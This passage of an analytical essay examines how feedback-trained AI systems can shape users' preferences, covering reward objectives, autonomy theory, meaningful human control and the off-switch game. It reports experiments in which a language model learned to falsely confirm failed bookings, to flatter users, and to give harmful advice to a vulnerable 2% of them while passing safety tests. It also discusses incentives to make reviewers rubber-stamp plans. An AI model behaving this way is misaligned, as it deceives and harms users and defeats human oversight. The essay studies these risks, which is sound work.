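Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version for simple cases in which the person can change only once and cannot change back. If the changed person gives higher rewards on average in the long run, influencing them is always the best strategy over a long enough period, because the accumulating gains eventually exceed the fixed amount of reward lost in changing them.

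Adding up ratings in this way can even favour influence that a person would reject both before and after being influenced. Suppose someone rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they rate the same two actions at 25 and 20, so they still prefer to be left alone. Yet over ten steps, leaving them alone earns a total of 50, while influencing them for nine steps and then stopping earns 185, because they rate both actions 20 points higher once influenced.

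Carroll and colleagues include both beliefs and preferences in *θ* because current methods for learning from people's ratings don't separate them well. Bob may therefore only have acquired false beliefs, in which case good evidence could change him back. For the same reason, a system trained on such ratings could be rewarded equally for misleading Bob and for changing what he values.

### Which version of Bob should count?

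Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives a developer might choose. The table shows what the system would do with Bob under each one over a long series of steps.

| Objective | Ratings that count | Result for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he holds at each step | Converts him |
| Final reward | Those he holds at the end, applied to every step | Converts him |
| Initial reward | Those he holds at the start, applied to every step | Leaves the original Bob alone, but keeps a converted Bob converted |
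| Natural-shifts reward | Those he would have held without the system | Does nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he holds at each step, provided he changes only as he would have without the system | Does nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those he holds now, for the next step only | Leaves the original Bob alone, but keeps a converted Bob converted |
| Privileged reward | One set that the developer considers correct | Depends on the developer's choice |
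| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of Bob must like the system's behaviour at least as much as inaction | Does nothing |

Final reward gives a system the strongest incentive to influence people, and would lead it to convert Bob even over a single step, because the converted Bob rates his conversion at +100. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

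Initial reward seems safer because the system gains nothing from Bob's new opinions. But if it first encounters Bob after his conversion, it will treat conspiracy theories as what he wants, and if he recovers by chance, it will convert him again. This is lock-in, where a system holds someone to preferences they would otherwise have outgrown. Asking Bob again every year may not help, because once converted, he will ask to stay as he is.

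Even a system that serves a person's initial preferences may not preserve them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. He comes to hate it, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

The natural-shifts objective is meant to avoid lock-in by letting the person change as they would have done anyway. An earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), used a similar idea. Its method estimates, before deployment, how a recommender would change users' preferences, and penalises changes that stray from a set of "safe" ones. In simulations, the penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe changes than the others. But somebody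 has to decide which changes are safe, and a change that would have happened without the system can still be bad, since Bob's friends might have turned him into a conspiracy theorist anyway.

"Without the system" is also hard to define. Unlike a chatbot, which can stay silent, a feed has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treated ordinary news as the neutral option, because they expected a site that ranks by upvotes to show it by default. They admit this choice was somewhat arbitrary.

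The strictest objectives avoid harming Bob by leaving him alone, and in most of the paper's examples the constrained real-time objective allows only this. A company that adopted one of these objectives might therefore have no product to offer.

### The same numbers with a different story

The failure of eight objectives doesn't prove that a ninth would fail. Carroll and colleagues make a better argument, using an example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and on the couch, scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she is energised, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100.

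Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want anyone to convert Bob. A rule that considers only the ratings and how they change can't treat the two cases differently, because the ratings and their changes are identical in both. If the trainer had to respect Diana's present wish to be left alone, this conflict would disappear, but the same rule would also block a lot of help that people are later grateful for.

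One could object that the numbers omit relevant facts, such as that Bob's new beliefs are false, or that Diana may have signed up for the trainer because she knew she would resist it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their description is incomplete, but doubt that developers could collect every such fact from users. This doubt seems right for a general-purpose assistant and less obviously right for a fitness app, whose developers could have it ask Diana in the morning what it should do in the evening. The argument shows that ratings alone cannot determine which influence is acceptable, but it does not rule out systems that use other information. Carroll and colleagues also observe that people usually help each other in acceptable ways without having solved the problem in theory.

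Another reply is that the system should convert Bob, because he will spend most of his life as a contented conspiracy theorist, and that may outweigh one bad moment. This assumes that 100 points of the original Bob's disgust equal 100 points of the converted Bob's pleasure, and nobody knows how to check that. Either version of Bob could also exaggerate his ratings. If the original Bob were told that the system plans over ten steps, he could rate the first conspiracy theory at −1,000 to avoid being converted. The converted Bob could respond by raising his own ratings, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely.

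### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Bob is an invented example, and the recommenders in the early simulations were very simple. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether real language models would learn similar behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies good or bad. The researchers trained it on those ratings and repeated the process several times.

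Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, the model learned to provide it. When others asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, it learned to leave out the risks. It also agreed more strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

In the booking tests, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. They gave bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it talked them out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

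Most of this behaviour exploited users' existing weaknesses. A false booking confirmation changes what a traveller believes, and flattery rewards an opinion they already hold. Talking the traveller out of the trip comes closest to preference shaping, because the model avoids a bad rating by getting the person to want something it can provide. Even then, the traveller may only have come to believe that the weather would be bad.

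In another test, only 2% of the simulated therapy users would reward harmful advice, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It still did this when the descriptions didn't say outright that the users were gullible. On a service with 100 million users, 2% would be two million people, but a company that checked 1,000 random conversations would expect only about 20 to involve such users.

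Standard tests missed much of the problem. Training on user ratings often had no effect on the model's scores for sycophancy and toxic language, and where only 2% of users were vulnerable, its scores were no worse than before training. The researchers tried adding conventional safety training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores, so a company could easily have concluded that the model had become safer.

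The researchers also had a second AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking tests the model stopped lying and more often talked users out of booking instead. The filter had removed the lying, which was easiest to recognise, but left the subtler persuasion, which still earned good ratings.

Reading the model's reasoning would not reliably have helped a human reviewer either. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out private reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, which a reviewer might well have found reassuring. They compare these justifications to motivated reasoning in people, and warn that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

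### How much simulated users can prove

The most obvious weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated. Researchers wrote the instructions that made these users reward bad advice, and in one setting they had the users enjoy the harmful action, which Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. The results are weak evidence of how often a commercial chatbot would learn such behaviour. The models are also old and small by current standards, although the same pattern appeared in a larger model with 27 billion parameters.

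Williams and colleagues reply that the simulation doesn't need to represent most people, because if even a small minority reward harmful behaviour, the model may learn to identify them during training. They add that repeatedly deploying a worsening chatbot to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They also cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, who found with real participants that training on human ratings can teach a model to convince people that its wrong answers are right.

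Ratings from real people can also reward the wrong behaviour, as they did in the experiments on sycophantic advice. It is unclear how often developers' other training and checks prevent a model from learning that behaviour.

### Short horizons

Bob's system benefits from changing his preferences only if it plans at least three steps ahead, and many deployed systems seem to optimize only for the next click or rating. On this view, slowly changing a person's values is a problem that future systems would pose.

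A short horizon does prevent some influence. A system can't learn a ten-step method of changing someone if training never rewards it for anything beyond the third step. The benefits of influence may also arrive too late to outweigh the downsides, as they do in Bob's case when the horizon is two steps.

But some influence works immediately. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more clicks at first but makes readers trust the site less afterward. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click shows the headline, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may make it long enough for the system to learn to make users addicted.

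The chatbot experiments also used short horizons. The model learned to lie and flatter in conversations of only one or two steps. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour did not increase much. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer tasks improve.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a site always shows the video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It chooses one video at a time, but the length of the session also depends on later videos and how the viewer reacts to them. The site collects data on the results, retrains its predictions and chooses again. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this leads to the same strategy as planning the whole session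 in advance. Real sites don't fully meet these conditions because viewers' habits change and the sites add filters for variety, and nobody has measured how much of the effect remains.

The bank that retrained its software every month was in a similar position. Each version was trained only to get the next recommendation accepted. But if the bank kept whichever version had the best acceptance rate over a year, it was selecting for any behavior that made officers more likely to agree with the software during that year.

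### Influence that people welcome

People often want help changing their preferences. Pupils go to school partly to develop new interests, and someone may see a therapist to stop wanting alcohol. A rule against all influence on preferences would prevent an AI tutor from getting pupils interested in a subject.

The unambiguous-desirability objective allows some influence of this kind. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The system is therefore allowed to encourage either career. It could not push a child who hates scales to practise the piano, even if the adult pianist would be grateful, because the child would rather be left alone.

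Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from giving it an incentive to keep them the same. A tutor whose reward doesn't depend on its pupil's tastes can still explain why a poem is good, and the pupil may come to love poetry. But a tutor that loses reward whenever the pupil's tastes change has a reason not to show the pupil the poem.

More recent work has moved towards guiding how preferences change. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that a person's preferences have several layers: short-term wants, practical goals, a sense of who they are, and general values. For example, a loan officer may want to go home at five, aim for a low default rate, think of themselves as someone who helps small businesses, and value fairness. Software that gets the officer home at five satisfies a short-term want, but it may gradually weaken the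 officer's sense of being someone who helps small businesses.

Kanwal and Tran propose that developers regulate how AI influences the development of these layers. Changes should be coherent, grounded in evidence, protected from manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection, and they should leave the person more capable. These requirements give developers criteria that ratings alone do not provide. Bob's conversion fails the evidence requirement, while Diana's new energy probably passes. The endorsement requirement is weaker, since a converted Bob would sincerely endorse his conversion. It is also hard to check, because people's answers depend on how the question is worded. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by Kahneman and Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. A system that regularly asks people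 whether they approve of how they have changed could influence them by how it asks.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled lock-in among people who each have a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps a model of its user's values and pulls the user towards the values in that model. Suppose an assistant learned two years ago that its user cares most about their career. The user's father has since fallen ill, but the assistant keeps suggesting conferences. Its model is out of date, and because the assistant is persuasive, it can change what the user values without gaining anything from the change.

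Their equations are simple without social influence and random variation. Let *V* be the user's values, *M* the assistant's model of them, and *E* the values that would suit the user's circumstances. At each step, *V* changes by *w*(*E* − *V*) + *α*(*M* − *V*), where *w* is how quickly the user learns from experience and *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls the user's values toward its model. *M* changes by *λ*(*V* − *M*), where *λ* is how quickly the assistant learns.

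If circumstances change at a constant speed, the user eventually follows at the same speed but some distance behind. Solving the equations shows that this distance is 1 + *α*/*λ* times what it would be without the assistant. With *α* at 0.3, the user lags seven times as far behind if *λ* is 0.05, but only twice as far if the assistant learns faster and *λ* is 0.3. These values are illustrative, and the assistant's pull is an assumption of the model, not a measurement from real people.

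Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants should adapt as their users change. This would help the person whose father is ill, but not Bob. An assistant that adapts quickly would learn his new values soon after his conversion and start helping him act on them. In their model, people use an assistant more when it matches their current values, even if those values no longer suit their circumstances, so Bob would probably rely on it as much as ever.

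## Whether control is still meaningful when preferences are shaped

Suppose the loan officer has worked with the bank's software for three years. The officer can override it without getting into trouble, and reads each file before looking at the recommendation. The baker applies again and the officer refuses, explaining that a bank shouldn't bet on a business whose takings fall by half every winter. The officer would have approved the same file three years earlier, but has since spent every working day with software that treated each possible loss as a reason to refuse.

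This officer has full power to override the software but doesn't want to. Haste, anchoring and fear of blame aren't why the officer refuses the application. The flip test wouldn't detect the software's influence, because the officer would still refuse if the software recommended approval tomorrow. To detect it, the bank would have to reverse the software's lean for the whole three years. The officer is hypothetical, since the experiments on feeds and rankings haven't shown that software changes people this much, but training a system on people's reactions can reward it for doing so.

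To judge independently is to respond to the evidence and to one's own aims. The officer who refuses does both, provided that avoiding every possible loss is the officer's own aim. Whether it is depends on what makes an aim someone's own.

### Tests of whether a preference is one's own

Philosophers discuss this as a question of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy from freedom. Freedom concerns whether people can act on their desires, and the officer is plainly free to approve the loan. Autonomy concerns whether a person's desires are independent and authentic.

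Harry Frankfurt proposed the most influential test in 1971. People have desires about their desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it. Frankfurt held that a person's will is free when the desire that moves them is the one they want to be moved by (quoted in Pomona College course notes). Gerald Dworkin developed a similar test and added that people must come to endorse their desires independently, without manipulation. Reath (1998) writes in *Autonomy, ethical* that, on such approaches, any values are compatible with autonomy if people accept them on their own.

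The officer is glad to be the kind of banker who refuses risky loans, and so easily passes Frankfurt's test. But a brainwasher could make someone endorse a motive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out, and that person would pass too. The meaning of endorsement is also unclear. If it only means recognising a desire as part of oneself, addicts can endorse their cravings. If it means approving of the desire, an officer who regrets being short-tempered with applicants would not count as owning that temper, though it is obviously the officer's own. Dworkin later replaced the requirement with the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

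John Christman's test is based on how the desire developed. Alfred Mele uses two cases to show why this might matter. Ann became a devoted scholar through her own choices, while brainwashers gave Beth the same values overnight. Accounts based only on present states of mind imply that Ann and Beth must be treated alike. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that defenders of these accounts usually accept this consequence.

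*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes Christman's conditions for an autonomous desire. The person must not have resisted the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended. The lack of resistance must not be due to factors that inhibit self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. A bank could roughly test this by showing the officer a month-by-month record of the software's recommendations beside the officer's own decisions, and asking whether the officer would have wanted to stop the change. One officer might say they would have switched the software off, and another might say that this is how anyone learns the job.

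The weak point is that slow changes give people little to resist. The officer was barely stricter in March than in February, and by the time anyone produces the whole record, the officer will judge it by the new values. There is also a risk of circularity because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it is very difficult to say which influences spoil a person's reasoning without already assuming what self-government is.

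In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that autonomy also requires an adequate range of options. Someone trapped in a pit with enough food to survive can decide when to eat and sleep, but is hardly running their own life. On this view, the bank officer's autonomy depends partly on the options the screen offers. If it offers only "approve" and "refuse", it leaves out a smaller loan, or one with lower repayments in winter, which may be what the baker needs.

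Raz held that bad options don't contribute to the value of autonomy. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this is too strong. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues that some people may need access to immoral options to have an adequate range. If Wall is right, a bank that hides every choice it considers unwise may reduce its officers' autonomy even when those choices are unwise. Still, more options would not help an officer who has stopped wanting them. Raz also required independence from coercion and manipulation, so his account doesn't depend on options alone, but it needs a definition of manipulation.

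A lack of options can also change the preferences themselves. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) is about these adaptive preferences, and its title comes from the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. The officer may have an adaptive preference too. Overriding a recommendation takes much longer than accepting it, so an officer with a full day of files doesn't have time to approve many seasonal businesses against the software's advice. Even without being persuaded by the software, the officer may come to believe that these businesses were bad risks, because that is more comfortable than believing that he or she turned away sound bakeries for lack of time.

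Elster argued that adaptation undermines autonomy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees, but his explanation is that adaptation works through causes the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox can't think "I call the grapes sour only because I can't reach them" and still believe they are sour. This suggests testing the officer's preference by telling them where it came from and seeing whether it survives. Someone who can't afford to travel and deliberately takes up gardening would pass, because they know why they did it.

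Donald Bruckner rejects much of this, arguing in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and in *Colburn on covert influences* (2011) that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences that form covertly. Bruckner has a point, since few people know why they like the music they like, and they seem no less themselves for it. The officer's case is worse because the officer now believes something about bakeries for a reason unrelated to bakeries.

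### When reflection is shaped too

Most of these tests rely on the officer's own reflection, which the software may also have changed. The officer now thinks that caution is the mark of a good banker and judges every other desire by that standard. The officer could check that standard against a higher one, but the software could have influenced the higher one too. Philosophers call this the regress problem, because the same question arises about each further standard.

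According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt tried to stop the regress in two ways. He first said that it ends when a person makes a decisive commitment, and later that it ends when a person is satisfied with their motives and feels no restlessness or resistance. Satisfaction does end the regress, but a thorough manipulator could produce the same satisfaction. The officer feels no restlessness, and a slow change is least likely to cause any.

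Philosophers disagree about how much the regress proves. Sarah Buss and Peter Railton take it as a reason to stop defining autonomy through deliberation or endorsement, while *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation* defends a deliberation-based theory against them.

Another approach tests whether the officer responds to reasons, rather than asking the officer to reflect. If the bank shows the officer good evidence that seasonal bakeries repay as reliably as other businesses, and the officer starts approving their loans, the officer is still responsive to reasons, regardless of how the caution began. This seems the most practical test for an employer, because it is based on what people do. But it works only where evidence bears on the question. Data can't settle how to weigh approving bad loans against rejecting sound bakeries, so if the software has changed how the officer weighs them, there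 may be no evidence that would change the officer back.

Responsiveness to evidence may also be the wrong test of whether an act is a person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona out of jealousy. Even if he is too jealous to respond to the evidence of her innocence, the killing still seems to be his own act.

A bank can learn from the regress without solving it. The regress arises because officers have only their own minds to check their aims with. Memos the officer wrote three years ago, or a colleague at a bank with different software, would offer a view that the officer's software has not influenced. Neither can prove which aims are really the officer's, but either could reveal that the aims have changed and give the officer a chance to object. The colleague is no help if every bank in the country buys the same software.

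### Hidden influence and careless influence

Dworkin and Raz both exclude manipulation, so their accounts depend on what manipulation is. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that it is hidden influence, in which the manipulator exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions without the person realising it. Michael Klenk replied in 2022 that manipulation is only sometimes hidden and is always careless, meaning that manipulators use whatever works without caring whether it shows the other person good reasons.

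The two definitions lead to different conclusions if the bank puts a red banner on files it wants officers to refuse and openly explains in the training manual that red increases compliance. The banner is hard to call manipulation on the first definition, because nothing about it is hidden. It is manipulation on Klenk's definition, because the bank chose red for its effect and not because it conveys a reason. The conclusions may also differ for software that quietly puts the baker's payment history on the first page because it is the best evidence of whether the baker will repay. That isn't manipulation on Klenk's definition, but it might be on the first, since the officer doesn't notice the ordering and it works partly because tired people read first pages more carefully.

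These definitions also suggest different remedies. If the problem is hidden influence, the bank can solve it by telling officers how the software works. That remedy seems too weak, because people who recognise a guilt trip can still feel guilty, and a warning did not stop a discriminatory AI from influencing the hiring and banking professionals in Gaudeul's study. If the problem is carelessness, the bank has to change how the software selects what to show.

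Klenk's definition fits trained systems better because it does not require a secret plan. A bank that keeps whichever wording officers accept most often selects wording without regard to whether it gives good reasons, even if everyone involved means well. The definition may be too broad, though. Few people would call it manipulation when a café plays cheerful music to sell more cake. A careless process can also produce good reasons by accident, if those are what officers accept.

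### The argument that every preference comes from outside

One reply is that none of this is new:

1. Every preference has causes outside the person, such as parents, schools and employers.
2. People nevertheless have preferences of their own.
3. So a preference can be a person's own even though its causes came from outside.
4. So a preference that came from a machine is as much the person's own as any other.

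Some philosophers reject the second step. They hold that if events beyond our control determine our motives, we never govern ourselves, so the officer had no autonomy for the software to take. Most people who worry about manipulation accept the first three steps. Bonicalzi and colleagues warn against imagining a self free of outside influence, because cognitive science research shows that choices depend heavily on context.

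The last step doesn't follow. A brainwasher's influence also comes from outside, so the same reasoning would make Beth's new values as much her own as Ann's are hers. The argument does establish that an outside origin isn't enough to disqualify a preference. Anyone who objects to the software has to object to something else about its influence, and there are four plausible candidates.

One difference between the software and teachers or parents is that training optimises the software for a single goal, such as acceptance, for as long as the bank keeps measuring it. Teachers and parents want many things, including the good of the child. Advertisers are more like the software, since they also aim at one result.

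The software can also tailor its influence, showing default statistics to one officer and a story about a bankrupt florist to another. The evidence that such tailoring works is fairly weak, although it worries many people. In the large British experiments on political persuasion, using personal information made messages only slightly more persuasive.

A strict manager might influence a dozen officers, while the software influences all 500 in the same direction, so fewer colleagues would notice if one officer's judgment drifted. Churches and newspapers have also influenced people on this scale, but they could not watch each person's reaction and adjust to it.

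That last difference, feedback, seems the most important. A con artist also adjusts to a victim's reactions, but only with a few people at a time, while software can do it with everyone at once. Feedback also reinforces whatever influence works, whether or not it is good for the person. A father who finds that nagging works but makes his daughter miserable has a reason to stop. But if a bank trains software only on whether the officer accepts its recommendations, the officer's later regret has no effect on the training.

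So machines can, but need not, differ from older influences in ways that matter. Bonicalzi and colleagues also think recommender systems can help people choose by removing irrelevant options. Software that the bank trained to serve the officer's considered aims might well leave the officer more independent than an overbearing manager would.

### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is supposed to be a stricter standard than having a person present. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops an account of it for autonomous weapons, then extends it to other systems, such as self-driving cars. The account starts from a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

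Their first condition is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. They explain this with Robert Nozick's idea that a person knows something only if they would have believed otherwise had it been false. One of their examples is an image classifier that sorted photographs of huskies and wolves correctly, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was not tracking the animals. Similarly, the bank's software tracks the officer's reasons only if it would have made different recommendations had the officer cared more about keeping bakeries open.

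The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a failure in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will deal with them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same can happen at a bank. The developer knows that the software assesses seasonal businesses poorly but thinks that the loan officers make the decisions. The officers know that they answer for the loans but think that the software interprets winter accounts correctly.

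Preference shaping creates a problem for tracking, because software that seems to track people's reasons may also have produced them. If the bank trains its software on what officers accept, the recommendations will change whenever the officers' aims do, even if the software shaped those aims. A thermometer that reads 25 degrees in a warm room is tracking the temperature. If someone sets a display to 25 and connects it to a heater that warms the room until it matches, the display is also correct, but it is controlling the temperature.

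Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that a system must track the *relevant* reasons, and that aims the software produced don't count. They say that which reasons are relevant, and whose, is a moral question that their definition leaves open. The reply is reasonable, but the bank would then need to know which of the officer's aims the software produced and whether that disqualifies those aims. The theories of autonomy were meant to answer these questions.

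The tracing condition helps more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare systems that nobody properly understands to actions under brainwashing or indoctrination, which respond to somebody's reasons but not to the agent's own. They also require someone to understand a system's possible effects in the world, which can include effects on the officers who use it. On this reading, a bank that has never checked whether its software changes its officers' aims doesn't have meaningful control of the software, however carefully it has tested the recommendations.

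A system could meet both conditions even if its developer knowingly manipulates the people who use it. If the developer knows that the software makes loan officers stricter, and wants that, the system tracks the developer's reasons and traces back to the developer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals, and that the reasons it tracks may belong to designers or policymakers instead of the person using it. The system in this example is therefore under human control, but the control belongs to the developer rather than the loan officer.

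### Assistants that act for one person

It is harder to say whose control it is when the system works for one person. *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?* (Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues, 2025) applies tracking and tracing to AI assistants that book travel, answer messages or negotiate contracts for someone. Such an assistant has to represent what its user wants. It could use the user's current desires or their idealised preferences, meaning what they would want with more time and knowledge.

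Suppose the baker often talks about wanting free evenings but accepts every order for a wedding cake. An assistant that copies the baker's behaviour will keep accepting orders, which may trap the baker in a routine they would like to escape. An assistant with an idealised picture of the baker might decline some, but the baker can't easily tell whether a refusal was wise or a malfunction. Kuilman and colleagues worry that users will accept a wrong decision because they assume the assistant knows better. The assistant could explain every choice, but reading the explanations would take up the time the assistant was supposed to save.

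People's preferences also drift, and Kuilman and colleagues ask how an assistant should follow them. A highly personalised assistant might follow its user's drift, while an impersonal one might follow the drift of a whole population or not change at all. The models of preference shaping add a further difficulty. If the baker stops wanting free evenings after a year with an assistant that filled them with orders, the assistant's records will show that the preference changed but not why.

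Control may also lie with someone other than the user. In one of Kuilman's examples, an assistant leaves out flights that its user would prefer, because the interests of other people outweigh the user's wish to arrive quickly. Someone may have meaningful control of that assistant, but it is "perhaps not under our own meaningful control". This may be acceptable, since most people would want an assistant to refuse to harm others. But a company that advertises "human control" should have to say who has that control.

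Kuilman and colleagues conclude that developers have described these assistants too vaguely for anyone to turn the two conditions into firm design requirements. Agents now do much of the work that the paper treated as partly speculative, so they are easier to describe, but choosing between the baker's current and idealised wishes has not become easier.

### The off-switch game

A simple calculation shows how much is at stake when a machine influences its reviewer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine that tries to benefit a person should let that person stop it. The machine has a plan but doesn't know how good it is for the person. It can act immediately, propose the plan and wait for the person to approve or stop it, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

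Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the machine acts without asking, the average value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A perfect reviewer approves the good plans and stops the bad ones, which raises the value to 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the reviewer also approves a quarter of the bad plans, the value falls by 0.4 × 0.25 × 10 = 1, to 5. If the machine has led the reviewer to approve everything, the value is 2, the same as if the machine had not asked.

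| Reviewer | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Value of asking | Gain over acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | All | None | 6 | 4 |
| Misses some bad plans | All | One quarter | 5 | 3 |
| Approves everything | All | All | 2 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | Half | Half | 1 | −1 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general point behind the last two rows. If approval is unrelated to the plan's quality, asking for it is never worth more than the better of acting and switching off. The override formula gives the same answer. For a machine that is right 60% of the time, it requires the reviewer's *h*/*f* to exceed 1.5, which is exactly the condition in this game for asking to be worth more than 2.

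The machine has a reason to ask because it is uncertain. Suppose it has good grounds to be 95% sure that its plan is worth +10 rather than -10, so that acting alone is worth 9. Asking a reviewer who approves a quarter of bad plans and wrongly stops one good plan in twenty lowers the value to 8.9, so the machine would serve the person slightly better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not give an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise points out that a machine has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too sure of what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

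In this game, a machine whose goal is to serve the person has no reason to lead its reviewer to approve everything, because that would lose the person 4 points of value. A system that instead earns one point for each approval averages 0.6 points with a perfect reviewer and 1 point with a reviewer who approves everything, so it benefits from a shift toward approving everything, even though that makes review worthless to the person.

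The game also assumes that the person's preferences stay fixed, so it treats a reviewer who approves a bad plan as making a mistake. But a reviewer whose preferences have changed may want the plan. Suppose the plans that were worth −10 are now worth +10 to this reviewer. Approving everything is then worth 10 by the new preferences, more than the 6 that a perfect reviewer achieved before, but still only 2 by the old ones. The calculation doesn't determine which number to use, just as Bob's ratings didn't determine which version of Bob should count.

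The model covers only one decision and assumes that the reviewer is the machine's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide. The calculation still shows how influence over reviewers can lead an organisation to abandon review. Once officers approve everything, asking them takes time and gains nothing, so a bank that looks only at its records could reasonably conclude that it no longer needs the officers.

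### Whether the officer is still in control

Control arguably survives when software shapes the officer's preferences, because the officer understands the file, can override the software and stands by the decision. Every profession changes what its members want, and we still regard a surgeon's caution as the surgeon's own even if it was learned in medical school. Denying that someone's preferences are their own also gives other people an excuse to overrule them. If the bank's managers could dismiss the officer's caution as the software's doing, they could dismiss any view they disliked. These are serious reasons to keep treating the officer as a responsible adult, but they are much less convincing as evidence that the officer still provides a check on the software, since a brainwashed reviewer could also understand the file and stand by the decision.

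The opposite conclusion is that the officer's control is only formal. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* argues that people can have plenty of options and feel no pressure while becoming less able to form and revise their own goals. It uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a future, which means confronting it as a choice of one's own, and drifting into it. The officer drifted into being stricter without ever considering the change and deciding on it. But people, including the surgeon, drift into much of what they value at work, so if drifting were enough to make control formal, hardly anyone would have real control.

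Control seems to be a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can be autonomous in general but not about one particular thing, as with some smokers, and that some philosophers divide autonomy into separate dimensions. The officer may judge forged invoices fully independently but seasonal businesses much less so. Technology can also add to autonomy. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, mentions work that counts it among the "scaffolding" people need to live autonomously. For example, software could remind officers of the aims they had when they started.

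If control is a matter of degree, a bank can always claim that its officers have some. The off-switch game provides a minimum standard. If an officer's approvals no longer depend on the merits of the loans, the review adds nothing, however the officer feels about it. Above that minimum, two officers who both refuse the baker can differ greatly in how much control they have. One has seen the record of the three years, checked how seasonal businesses repay, and decided that the stricter policy is right. That officer arguably has more control than on the first day in the job. The other has never learned that anything changed and would be dismayed to find out.

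The second officer made the decision, and the baker can fairly ask the officer to explain it. But the bank can't count the refusal as independent confirmation that the software was right, because the officer's standard came from the software. The officer also shouldn't carry all the responsibility, because the managers chose the software, decided what to train it on and had three years of records in which they could have noticed the change.

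## Ways to protect independent judgment, and how well they work

The managers who had three years of records could also have protected their officers' judgment from the start. A safeguard may protect what an officer believes about a file without protecting what the officer wants, and some popular safeguards have done badly in tests.

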